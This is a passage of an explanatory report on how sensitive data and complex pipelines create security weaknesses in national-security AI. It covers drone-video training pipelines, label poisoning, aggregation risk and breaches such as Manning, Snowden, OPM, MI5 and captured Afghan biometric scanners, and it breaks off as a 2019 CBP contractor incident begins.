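# How Sensitive Data and Complex Pipelines Create Security Weaknesses in National-Security AI

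## What a national-security data pipeline is and where it can be attacked

A data pipeline is the series of steps between collecting data and acting on it. Armies, intelligence services and police forces run many of them. Some end in an analyst's report and others in a machine-learning model, a program that can identify a face, a voice or a vehicle by itself. The model learns what a tank looks like from examples, often millions of them, rather than from written rules. *AI Data Security* (2025) warns that anyone who can tamper with those examples can change the model's decisions. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner services in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

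Security specialists group the possible harms by whether they damage data's confidentiality (it stays secret), integrity (it stays correct) or availability (it stays usable). Theft breaks confidentiality, alteration breaks integrity, and jamming or deletion breaks availability. The US intelligence agencies' definition of integrity, which the NSA guidance quotes, also requires that someone be able to verify that nobody changed the data unexpectedly in transit. A system can lose one of these properties and keep the others. For example, if someone steals a copy of a video, the owner can still play the original and may not learn of the theft for years.

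Drone video is a good example because there is some public information about most of the pipeline it passes through. Suppose an army wants a vehicle detector, a model that analyzes video from its drones and draws a box around every truck, tank and rocket launcher.

### Why public data will not do

Photographs on the internet mostly show military vehicles as their owners like to present them, clean, in daylight and from the side. The army could try to train its detector on these, but the detector will have to recognize vehicles under netting, at dusk, from above and through a heat camera. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an article from an outlet backed by Ukraine's government, lists what a military model's training data needs to include, such as tanks from many angles, explosions on thermal imaging, concealed vehicles, and drones flying through electronic warfare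 (the jamming and deception of radio signals).

Simulated battlefields fill some of the gap. But Peter Kant of Enabled Intelligence argues in DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) that no simulation reproduces every kind of weather, terrain and surprise. Ukraine's defence ministry, which holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a collection of that scale and quality is "virtually impossible" for private companies to build. Neither source is neutral, since Kant's company sells labelled combat footage and the ministry offers access to its frames. Their reasoning still holds up, because only someone who flies over an enemy's vehicles in combat can film them there.

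The same goes for people and signals. *National security relies more and more on big data. Here's why* (Van Puyvelde, Coulthart and Hossain, 2017) describes models that sort intercepted phone calls by how suspicious they are. Such a model has to learn from intercepted phone calls, which no agency can download.

Such data is sensitive both because it shows the target and because it reveals where the collector's drones fly, how good their cameras are, and what the crews looked at or ignored.

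### Seven stages of drone video

In the collection stage, crews record video with cameras, sometimes on a very large scale. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, gathered more than two million hours of video from over 15,000 drones, by its founder's count in Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*. Its builders wanted to put the feeds of all nearby crews on one screen, and realised only afterwards that the recordings could train AI. Live video loses much of its value within hours, but a training archive stays valuable for years, so protection designed for the live feed may be too weak for the archive. An enemy who brings down a drone may recover recordings from it, and one who jams it blocks collection altogether. An enemy can also corrupt the data without using a computer, by placing a decoy tank where a drone will film it, and every later stage then passes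 on the false data.

The video travels from the aircraft by radio or satellite to a ground station, and link operators and network staff handle it along the way. In July 2009 the US military found hours of its own drone footage on the laptop of a captured Shiite militant in Iraq. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) reports that militants had recorded the unencrypted downlink with software that cost $25.95. This breached the video's confidentiality, but nothing suggested that the militants could steer the aircraft. Officers had discussed the missing encryption in 2004 and 2005. They worried then that Russia or China might attack the video's integrity by doctoring it and feeding it to commanders, which would be worse than watching it. Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern, and officials assumed that insurgents could not exploit the flaw.

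David Kahn, the head of a company that sold encrypted communications, said in Computerwoche's *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks* that the link was left open because soldiers without security clearances needed the video and encryption would have shut them out. Kahn had a product to sell, but the trade-off he described between security and access is real. After the interception was discovered, the Pentagon began encrypting all its drone feeds from Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. Officials did not make clear how many of the feeds were already encrypted.

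On the ground, database administrators and cloud companies store and maintain the footage. Copies and related documents also end up on individual officers' computers. In 2018 a hacker offered to sell maintenance course books for the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed US drone, and a list of the airmen assigned to a Reaper maintenance unit. Recorded Future's *Military Reaper Drone Documents Leaked on the Dark Web* (2018) reports that he took them from an Air Force captain's computer through a badly configured router. The router served the captain's home network, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Weekly Roundup 7/16/18* (2018). The hacker also boasted of watching footage from a Predator drone over the Gulf of Mexico. An intruder with write access to a video archive could also swap or delete clips, or encrypt the whole archive and demand a ransom.

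Raw video must be labelled before it can be used to train a detector. In the labelling and preparation stage, people draw boxes round the vehicles and name them, and engineers crop, resize and sort the frames. Governments often contract this work out. In 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, gave Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. The company's Ukrainian collection contains more than half a million hours of footage, and Kant did not tell DefenseScoop where it came from. His customers may know more. If they do not, their provenance (the verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it) goes back only as far as the contractor.

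Labels are worth stealing on their own because they show which vehicles an army can tell apart and which it lumps together as "truck". A labeller who marks launchers as lorries can teach the detector to overlook launchers. This is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data so that a model learns what the attacker wants. An attacker who only locks the contractor out of its systems still delays the detector from learning to recognise a new vehicle.

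Training brings in software developers, often from outside companies, who need to work with the footage. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform lets them do this without giving them a copy. Developers submit their code, the ministry's machines run it against the data, and the developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself", Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence firms may train models there on the same terms. The ministry vets Ukrainian applicants for ties to Russia and for sanctions. Large firms audit the platform every year, though UNITED24 Media acknowledges that this does not make it immune to a breach.

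The design prevents the easiest theft, copying a folder of footage. But outside developers' code now has to run on the platform alongside the footage, so the ministry must trust or inspect that code. The trained model, a file of numbers, also has to leave the platform before it can be used on a drone, and anyone who steals that file gets the benefit of the footage without seeing it. An attacker can also change the detector by altering the training code, without touching the images, or stop the work by disabling the computers.

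In use, the detector runs in a command post or on the drone itself, and operators and field technicians handle it. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, the country's system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. At that rate, it misses three in ten targets even without an attack, so a few more misses caused by an attacker would be hard to notice. Enemies also capture hardware in the field. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes a Russian drone that chose its own target, a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and carried an unencrypted Nvidia computer. Anyone who recovers such a computer in working order can try to read its contents. An opponent who captured a detector could also test camouflage against it until something worked.

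The sharing stage sends results to commanders, other agencies and allies. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces by region or function, do this through the Maven Smart System, an AI-powered command platform. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Stanley wants a "golden thread" of data from sensor to decision, and the Pentagon is adding supply, readiness and budget data to the same platform. Someone who steals data at this stage gets the conclusions instead of the raw video, and so learns what the army has found and, by omission, what it has missed. A false detection inserted here could reach a commander without passing any earlier check. An outage also does more damage once the older systems are gone.

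Shared data also spreads beyond the uses its collectors had in mind. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain was the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers Labs, and that the first product due from the arrangement will guard a British defence site against protesters and hostile intelligence-gatherers. Airports, prisons and railways are possible later customers. Under the NSA guidance, an AI system's outputs should generally carry the same classification as its input data. Applied strictly, this rule means that a dot on a map from a secret feed stays secret, so the soldiers without clearances in 2009 could not have used it.

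### Labels, and what they miss

Classification restricts who may see information. Under *EO 13292*, President George W. Bush's 2003 order, US officials mark information Top Secret if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret if they expect "serious damage", and Confidential if they expect "damage". These three levels still apply.

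Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below them, but law or policy still requires agencies and their contractors to protect it. The category exists for material like the Reaper course books, which were unclassified but could help an enemy judge the aircraft's weaknesses. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that CUI rules for federal contractors were close to completion in October 2026. The rules will require firms to report breaches within 72 hours and to meet security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A few months earlier, *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) reported that contractors were still unsure which information they had to protect and whose job it was to identify it. This problem is more basic, because a reporting deadline does little to protect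 a file that nobody has recognised as CUI.

Even perfect labelling can leave secrets exposed, because officials usually label items one at a time. Aggregation risk, also called the mosaic effect, is the danger that items harmless on their own reveal a secret when someone combines them. An invented example is a country with 60 military airfields and three records that nobody would think to classify.

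| Record | Who holds it | Airfields it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen ordered more meals from early March | A catering firm | 20 |
| A depot delivered a part that fits only one type of drone | A parts supplier | 5 |
| A public notice warned neighbours of night flights from mid-March | Anyone | 8 |

One airfield appears on all three lists. If the lists were unrelated, we would expect about 0.2 airfields to appear on all of them by chance (60 × 20/60 × 5/60 × 8/60), so the match deserves attention, though it is not yet proof. An outsider who also knows the size of the meal order, say forty a day, has a fair description of a secret unit that none of the records mentions: about forty people with a known type of drone, flying at night from a known place.

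Intelligence agencies do this to their opponents deliberately. Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe techniques such as association mining, which looks for names and places that repeatedly appear together across many documents, and link analysis, which maps connections between people and organisations and has helped to find the critical members of terrorist networks. Both work equally well on an agency's own records once somebody else has them. *Big Data as a National Security Issue* (Stephan, 2024) explains this more generally by treating a large data set as an emergent system, which has properties that none of its parts has, just as a gas has properties that a single molecule lacks. It concludes that protecting the records inside a data set and controlling what the whole set makes possible are largely separate tasks. In the drone archive, for example, one clip shows a field, but two million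 hours of footage may show where the crews launch from and which stretches of the front nobody watches.

### Who does the damage

Stephan observes that every state with big data treats it as something to defend and to attack. Most planning therefore puts foreign intelligence services first. They have money and patience, and they usually gain by staying unnoticed. They are also the most likely to try altering data, since a subtly wrong detector is worth more to an enemy army than to anyone else. Criminals want something to sell. The man with the Reaper files advertised them on a hacking forum, which is how Recorded Future's analysts found him. A foreign service would be very unlikely to advertise such files, but it could buy them once they were for sale.

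Insiders such as administrators, analysts and contractors' labellers already have permission to open the data, so encryption and passwords do little to stop them. An agency has to look for odd behaviour instead, such as someone opening far more files than the job requires. Careless staff give attackers access unintentionally. The Air Force captain had not set the password that would have protected his files, and the stolen material included his certificate for completing cyber-awareness training. Recorded Future identified more than 4,000 other routers with the same weakness. Sorting attackers in this way helps in choosing defences, but it can also mislead. The Joint Staff was focused on national militaries, but insurgents recorded the video using a $26 program.

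### How the risks of many stages add up

Count labelling and preparation separately, since a contractor often does one and the agency's own engineers the other, and the pipeline has eight stages. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of compromise in a year. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the risk to any real system. Each stage then has a 0.98 chance of getting through the year untouched. If the stages are independent, meaning that trouble at one makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all eight get through is 0.98^8, or about 0.85. The chance of at least one compromise is what remains:

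1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 0.149, or about 15%.

Over five years, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Eliminating the risk at one stage barely helps, because the other seven still carry a combined yearly risk of 13%. Halving the risk at every stage brings the yearly total below 8%.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the stages are compromised independently. Suppose that one administrator account can open all eight stages, which makes them easier to maintain, and that an attacker has a 2% chance of getting hold of it in a year, in addition to the separate risk at each stage. The chance of at least one compromise rises only a little, to 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%. But the chance that all eight stages are compromised in the same year rises from 0.02^8, about 3 in 100 trillion, to at least 2%, because whoever holds the account can copy the video, change the labels and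 switch off the detector. Zero trust, a design that checks every request for data wherever it comes from, is partly an attempt to limit what an attacker can reach with one stolen login.

Consolidation like Maven's lowers the chance of any compromise but raises the chance of one that reaches everything. If a single platform with a 2% yearly risk of compromise replaced eight separate systems, each with the same risk, the yearly chance of some compromise would fall from 15% to 2%, and the chance of a compromise that reached everything would rise from practically nothing to 2%.

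## Pooled records and the people who copied or stole them, 2001–2019

Before September 11, 2001, several American agencies held information about the hijackers, but nobody put it together. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, reported in 2004 that the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify one of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi, in January 2000. Another agency had to ask for it, and none did. Other reports went out only through compartmented channels, which reach a short list of people cleared for that particular secret. In other cases, someone asked for the information, but the agency holding it could not share it.

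The remedy was to connect the agencies' records and open them to many more people. This gave analysts a better chance of spotting the next plot, but it also meant that anyone who misused a login could take much more.

### From "need to know" to "need to share"

The Commission blamed the "need to know" rule that intelligence agencies had followed throughout the Cold War. Under this rule, officials see a secret only after showing that they need it. This limits what any one traitor can give away, but it depends on someone knowing in advance who will need a piece of information, which is impossible for a plot nobody has discovered yet. Officials also had a reason to withhold information, because they could be prosecuted or disciplined for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. The Commission wanted agencies to adopt a culture of "need to share" instead.

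Under the Commission's plan, the author of a report would separate the content from the sources and methods behind it, and send out the most shareable version first. A reader who needed more could request it through the network, which would grant or deny the request under fixed rules, and each query would leave an audit trail showing who had looked at what. Agencies would protect their secrets by controlling access to each piece of data, so joining the network would not give a reader access to everything on it. The Commission took this design from a task force of the Markle Foundation, a private foundation in New York. The Commission thought the necessary technology already existed and the government lacked only the rules for using it.

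Congress acted on information sharing within months, but the audit trails took much longer. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, and ordered agencies to build what became the Information Sharing Environment, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Manning and the secret network

By 2010 the Pentagon was running the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), a separate internet for material classified up to Secret. Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011) explains that the military wanted its people to have easy access to this material. They could download it and carry it between secret networks, including those of coalition partners, because troops in Iraq needed to work fast. A Pentagon official later told senators, "We took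 that risk", according to TechCentral.ie's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*.

Chelsea Manning, an Army private who worked in intelligence support in Iraq, used that freedom to copy hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents, including some 260,000 State Department cables, which she gave to the publishing site WikiLeaks. A private in Baghdad did not need the correspondence of embassies all over the world, but she could open it without showing a need for it. She copied files to compact discs at her work computer without setting off an alarm. The Army learned of the copying only because she confided in a stranger online, who reported her.

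Senators were more troubled by the failure to detect the copying than by the wide access. Collins (2011), in *Information Sharing in the Era of Wikileaks*, deplored an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls" but also warned against a knee-jerk retreat from sharing. The distinction was reasonable, because an analyst tracking a bomb-maker may have good cause to read an embassy cable from another region, but not a quarter of a million of them. A count of files each user opened per day would have distinguished Manning from her colleagues. Six years earlier, the Commission had recommended keeping the records needed for such a count.

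The Pentagon's first fix was to stop most SIPRNet terminals from writing to discs and other removable media. It had done so by March 2011 and was installing software to report on copying at the rest, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). Teresa Takai, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in testimony reposted by Vulners that the change covered almost 90% of some 220,000 computers. This was the most clearly successful fix of the period because it was cheap, easy to check on any given machine, and closed the exact route that Manning had used. However, people operating the remaining machines, of which there were at least 22,000, could still copy files to removable media.

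In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (White House, 2011). It required each agency with a classified network to name a senior official to oversee both sharing and protecting data, to set up an insider-threat programme (a team that looks for signs of misuse by people with access), and to assess its own compliance annually. A steering committee of senior officials would set goals, and an Insider Threat Task Force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence would write minimum standards within a year. The secretary of defense and the director of the NSA would jointly develop technical standards.

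The order gave these bodies limited power to check whether agencies complied. They could carry out independent assessments, but they had to consult another agency's head before examining its systems, and all of their work depended on available funding. Early progress was also uneven. In *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, a fact sheet issued the same day, the White House reported "significant progress" on removable media and said that officials had limited the number of people allowed to use them, while on auditing they had begun planning to define a policy.

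### Snowden and the people who run the machines

Edward Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor, for much of that time as a systems administrator. In 2013 he copied a very large number of documents about the agency's surveillance programmes and gave many of them to journalists, who began publishing in June. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he had copied about 1.5 million documents. For the twenty months before the loss, the NSA's director had been jointly responsible for the government's technical standards for preventing such losses.

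The measures taken after Manning's leak, such as locking ordinary users' disc drives, were poorly suited to stopping a system administrator like Snowden. An administrator's work includes moving files between machines, repairing accounts and opening folders that other people cannot. Administrators, whom security staff call privileged users, may also be able to edit the logs that would show what they did.

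In February 2014 Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, sent agencies the White House's *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* (2014), which added further requirements. Agencies had to review every privileged user and cut the number of them. They also had to divide administrators' duties, so that the person who ran a database did not also manage encryption keys or copy files to removable media, and give administrators separate accounts for separate tasks. Logs of administrators' actions had to be stored where the administrators could not reach them, and insider-threat staff had to read them. A second person had to approve any transfer from a classified network to removable media, with exceptions for routine processes such as encrypted backups.

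The second-person rule can greatly reduce the risk of theft. Suppose one administrator in a thousand would steal files given the chance. If the second person is chosen independently and checks each request properly, a theft needs two dishonest people, and the chance that both are dishonest is one in a million. But if the second person approves requests without reading them, the chance is one in a thousand again. Monaco acknowledged in the memo that "technical fixes alone cannot fully mitigate the threat posed by a determined insider", so it also covered training, performance reviews and automated checks of employees' financial and other records.

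Some of the measures reversed the 2004 policy. Monaco told agencies to search the shared portals they had spent years filling and take down particularly sensitive material until they could limit its readers to "those with a need to know". Authors were to put less into each report, issue plainer versions for wider audiences, and avoid gathering many sensitive facts into one document, to reduce aggregation risk. The plainer versions were close to what the Commission had originally wanted.

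Most of the deadlines fell in 2014, and agencies had to meet them within their existing budgets. Monaco also reminded them to finish the insider-threat programmes Obama had ordered in 2011, so the central reform after Manning was still incomplete more than two years later.

### The break-in at the personnel office

The recipients of Monaco's memo included the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources department. The memo gave OPM new duties covering classified networks, but OPM kept its most valuable records, the files of people who had applied for security clearances, on unclassified networks.

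These records had also been pooling for years. OPM handed its vetting work to a private company in 1996, took over vetting for the armed forces in 2005 and hired two more contractors in 2009, according to The CyberWire. The 9/11 Commission had recommended that a single agency handle clearances and keep them in one database, so that new officials could start work sooner. By 2017 OPM was carrying out more than 95% of the government's background investigations, about 2.2 million a year, with around 5,300 employees, according to *OPM Has Improved Controls, but Further Efforts Are Needed* (2017), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

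OPM's own auditors had been warning about its security since 2007. Esser (2015), the agency's assistant inspector general for audits, told Congress in *OPM* that each office had long run its own computers, often under staff who had no security background and did this work alongside another job. In 2014, 11 of the agency's 47 major systems were operating without a valid authorisation, the formal check that a system is safe enough to use. Two of the unauthorised systems supported background investigations. Two others hosted over 65% of all the systems that OPM ran itself, so a flaw in either could expose most of the agency. Esser's office advised the director to consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but she did not shut down any of them.

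OPM's login rules were weak for its major applications. Two-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a smart card, so a thief with only the password cannot get in. Federal agencies were supposed to have it on all their systems by the start of the 2012 fiscal year. By late 2014, over 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to join the network, but none of the 47 major applications required one. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) adds that the agency had no complete list of its servers, databases and network devices. Esser told Congress that the agency's monitoring tool received data from only 80% of major systems.

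The fullest public account of what followed is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). Republican staff wrote it, and the committee's Democrats rejected parts of it (Robinson, *The final word on the OPM breach?*, 2016), so its harshest judgements of OPM's leaders warrant caution. But the inspector general had documented the underlying weaknesses before anyone in Congress took an interest. The dates below come from the committee's timeline, as summarised by the security news site Krebs on Security (2016).

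On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The two agencies chose to watch the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1, hoping to learn what X1 wanted. This is a normal counterintelligence technique, but while the agencies watched, X1 removed manuals and other documents that together described OPM's systems and the people who ran them.

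On 7 May, while the defenders were focused on X1, a second intruder, X2, logged in with the OPM credentials of an employee at KeyPoint, one of the companies that carried out background investigations. Because the credentials were valid, the login looked like ordinary contractor access. X2 then installed malware and a backdoor. Later that month, the defenders saw X1 installing software that records keystrokes on database administrators' workstations, which brought X1 close to the clearance files. They expelled X1 on 27 May in an operation they called the Big Bang and believed they had solved the problem, but X2 was still in the network.

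X2 then moved around OPM's systems for weeks and took the background-investigation files in July and August. In December the attackers took 4.2 million personnel records, which OPM kept in a data centre shared with the Department of the Interior. They began taking fingerprints on 26 March 2015. OPM found the first sign of X2 on 15 April 2015, 343 days after the KeyPoint login. A contract employee had traced outgoing data to an internet address registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name.

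The committee concluded that the breach was preventable, and that two-factor login for remote users would have shut the intruder out. The second conclusion is only partly right, because it depends on timing. A smart card stops someone who has only a stolen password but does much less against someone who has already installed another way in, so OPM needed the cards before 7 May 2014. It adopted two-factor login for remote users in early 2015, and the attackers still took the fingerprints in late March. The committee could not establish exactly how the attackers first got in. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that OPM had logged so little of its network activity that nobody will ever know for certain everything the attackers took.

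The attackers are known to have taken background files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of about 5.6 million. Adding the 4.2 million personnel records to the background files and subtracting the 3.6 million people who appeared in both gives GAO's total of 22.1 million people. The committee linked the intrusions to the hacking groups Axiom and Deep Panda, and most observers blame the Chinese government, but as of 2017 the U.S. government had never officially done so, according to Nextgov's *After Huge Hack, OPM Still Hasn't Learned Its Lesson* (2017).

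### What a clearance file is worth to a foreign service

Applicants for a security clearance have to disclose information that somebody could use against them, including debts, drug use, heavy drinking and treatment for mental illness. Their files also cover past addresses, relatives and friends. The government collects this information to judge who might be open to blackmail or bribery. A foreign intelligence service can use the same answers to choose whom to target and how to approach them. Joel Brenner, a former NSA senior counsel, called the information "crown jewel material" in *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

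Fingerprints, childhood addresses and family ties abroad can't be cancelled like a stolen bank card. An officer who travels under a false name in 2035 will still have the fingerprints taken when they applied in 2014. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, said "There's no fixing it", which American Affairs' *Data-Broke* interprets as meaning that the damage will last until the youngest people in the files retire. For someone who applied at 25 in 2014, that could be the 2050s. The stolen records also include people who applied for federal jobs as far back as the mid-1980s, some of whom were never hired, as the House committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, noted in the security publication Dark Reading.

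The OPM breach also exposed CIA officers whose files were not among the stolen records. The CIA ran its own background checks and kept those files out of OPM's pool. But CIA officers abroad often pose as State Department staff, and real State Department staff did have files at OPM. A foreign intelligence service could therefore compare an embassy's staff list with the stolen records and scrutinize anyone missing. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing for this reason, according to Krebs on Security, which cited Washington Post reporting. The CIA could not have prevented this exposure by guarding its own files better, because it came from combining two other sets of records.

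Besides the loss of confidentiality, a source in the intelligence agencies raised a question about integrity with Krebs on Security. The source asked whether attackers who could roam the system for so long could also have granted clearances to their own recruits. The site had heard no good answer by September 2016. Nothing public suggests that this happened, but the sparse logs make it hard to rule out. A single false approval would be more useful to a spy service than thousands of stolen files, and much harder to notice.

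### Repairs that lagged behind the breach

The government offered the victims three years of credit monitoring and identity-theft protection, which it extended to ten after Congress stepped in. These services help if a criminal opens a bank account in a victim's name, but they don't protect a victim from being approached at a conference by a stranger who has learned about their gambling debts from the stolen records.

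OPM was slow to repair its systems. Late in 2015 the inspector general's staff found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorisation, about twice as many as the year before, partly because managers had paused authorisations while they modernised the network. US-CERT gave the agency 19 recommendations in September 2015. By May 2017 OPM had completed 11 of them, and GAO judged that four of the remaining eight needed more work even though OPM considered them finished. For at least seven of the 19, the agency had recorded all the work as done in the autumn of 2015 and then went 17 months without checking whether it had worked. GAO also examined three of OPM's most important systems and found that one stored data without encryption and another sent data without it. The agency had reduced its number of network administrators, but could not show that its other privileged accounts were still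 necessary.

By September 2018 OPM had carried out 51 (64%) of the 80 recommendations GAO had made since the breach, according to WEIS Radio. The other 29 were still open more than three years after a breach over which the agency's leaders lost their jobs. These figures don't measure how much safer OPM had become, because they count a missing policy document the same as an unencrypted database.

The largest change was to move responsibility for the computers from OPM to the Pentagon. In 2016 the Obama administration set up a National Background Investigations Bureau inside OPM, and the Pentagon agreed to build, run and protect its systems. The Pentagon had far more security staff and could reuse controls it already had. But the new design kept the records in one pool, so it lowered the chance of a breach without reducing what a successful thief would get. The Pentagon's own personnel breach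 of 2025–26 makes the choice look less safe than it did. The old systems also had to keep running for about three more years until investigators closed the cases on them.

The House committee recommended that federal agencies move towards zero trust, which addresses the route X2 took more directly than any of the other proposals. Under zero trust, an attacker could still have gained control of the KeyPoint account, but could have used it to reach only the cases that employee was working on.

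### MI5 and the copies it could not account for

Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, had a related problem without any known theft. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows British agencies to intercept communications and collect data in bulk, but they must limit how many people see the material and how many copies they make, and destroy it once they have no lawful reason to keep it. Judges who approve warrants rely on the agencies' assurances that they follow these safeguards.

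In May 2019 the home secretary, Sajid Javid, told Parliament that MI5 had found "compliance risks" in some of the computer systems where it stored and analysed data. Documents released the next month, in a court case brought by the civil liberties group Liberty, showed that MI5 had material in systems where it could not be sure who had access, how many copies existed or whether anyone had deleted them on time. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, who oversees how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers, concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against the agencies, found that the unlawful retention had run from late 2014 to April 2019 and that senior people at MI5 had known enough to act much sooner.

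An agency can easily end up holding data that it has promised a judge it no longer has. For example, an analyst might export a few thousand records from a well-governed database to a shared folder because the tool she needs runs there. The database deletes its copy on the due date, but the folder has no due date. By then a colleague has copied half of the folder for another case, and the backup system has saved both the folder and the colleague's copy. Each step is useful to somebody, and none looks like a breach. Several years later, the agency still has the data, under access rules that nobody has reviewed.

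Disc locks and second-person approval do little about copies that never leave the building. Controlling those copies requires an inventory of where the data has gone and a way to ensure that deleting data removes every copy. OPM's auditors had found that OPM also lacked such an inventory. After Fulford's findings, MI5 set up a programme to bring its systems back under control, and his office inspected it more closely while the work went on.

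## Data exposed where it is collected: field devices, contractors, apps and brokers, 2010–2026

MI5 lost count of the copies of data inside its own buildings. Data is usually collected outside such buildings, at checkpoints and border crossings and on people's phones, where it is harder to protect. The equipment has to work without a guard or a network connection, and it gets lost, captured or left behind. An agency may not own the equipment either. It can order its own staff to encrypt a hard drive, but it has to trust a contractor to keep to the contract, and it may never have dealt with the company whose app is running on a soldier's phone.

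### Scanners and databases left in Afghanistan

In 2004 the Pentagon created the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), a central store for the fingerprints, iris scans and photographs that American forces took in Iraq and Afghanistan. It covered detainees and suspects, as well as Afghans who applied for jobs on American bases or worked on US-funded projects. Under a military guide, commanders were to enrol everyone living in their area and record each person's home, work and tribe. ABIS eventually held records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, seven months after the Taliban took Kabul.

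Soldiers enrolled people with a handheld scanner called the HIIDE (Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment), which could also compare a person's irises and fingerprints with records in its own memory. Two American service members told Human Rights Watch that each scanner could hold at least several thousand profiles, which showed which US agency an Afghan worked for. A newer version relied more on the internet and stored less, but it still kept the profiles of local people working on US projects. Local storage let a patrol identify someone without a connection, but anyone who captured a working scanner might get a list of people in that district who helped the Americans.

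The Taliban reportedly captured some of these scanners in August 2021. They also took over the ministries and courts that ran the Afghan government's own systems, several of which were built with foreign money. It is less certain which data they could access.

| System | Whose data it held | Taliban access, as far as anyone has established |
|---|---|---|
| ABIS (US military) | Suspects, detainees and Afghans working for the US | Captured scanners reportedly gave them part of it |
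| National electronic identity card | Ordinary Afghans, with religion, tribe and profession | They control the ministry; use unconfirmed |
| AABIS (Afghan copy of ABIS) | Soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown |
| APPS (army and police payroll) | Soldiers and police, their relatives and two character witnesses each | Disputed |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families | Judges are convinced of it, on indirect evidence |
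| Intelligence service payroll | Intelligence staff | A former official says yes; unverified |

The dispute over APPS matters most, because a list of every soldier's relatives and home village would be more useful to the Taliban than any scanner. One former official told a journalist that the Taliban had it, but a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that they did not. The adviser had heard from ministry technicians and a senior employee of the contractor that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell. Those sources believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. The US government did not give a substantive answer. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* called access "far from clear", which still seems right.

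Most of the evidence that the Taliban used the data comes from the people they were looking for. A former commander said fighters held him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his eyes with a HIIDE and told him they would kill him if they could confirm he had been in the military. They found no match. A judge said fighters looked for her at her mother's address, which she believed only the Supreme Court system recorded, though a neighbour could have given it to them. A Taliban brigade commander told an American news site that his unit was searching national databases with US-made scanners, but he had an interest in frightening people. The former commander's account is harder to dismiss because he had used the same scanner in training and recognised it.

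His escape does not show that the scanners were useless, because each one held profiles of local people. A person in ABIS would have a 1 in 500 chance of being on a scanner that held 5,000 profiles drawn at random from the database's 2.5 million. The danger was far greater for someone who stayed near the base where they had worked. Biometric Update also relays an Army Special Operations veteran's view that the Taliban might need outside help to get into the devices, and could perhaps get it from Pakistan.

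If the adviser's account is accurate, cutting off APPS was the only remedy that worked in time. Irises cannot be replaced, just as OPM could not replace fingerprints. Some Afghans had protected themselves years earlier by lying about their jobs when they registered for identity cards. Five of the six judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had not given their real profession, and a deputy commander had registered as a farmer. This kept their work secret but damaged the register's integrity, because it was now wrong about the people the state most needed to identify.

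### The contractor's hard drive

In 2018 Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, began testing cameras at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas that photographed people in moving cars. CBP hired Unisys to build the system, and Unisys hired a smaller company, Perceptics, to supply the cameras. *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, describes the cybersecurity incident that followed.

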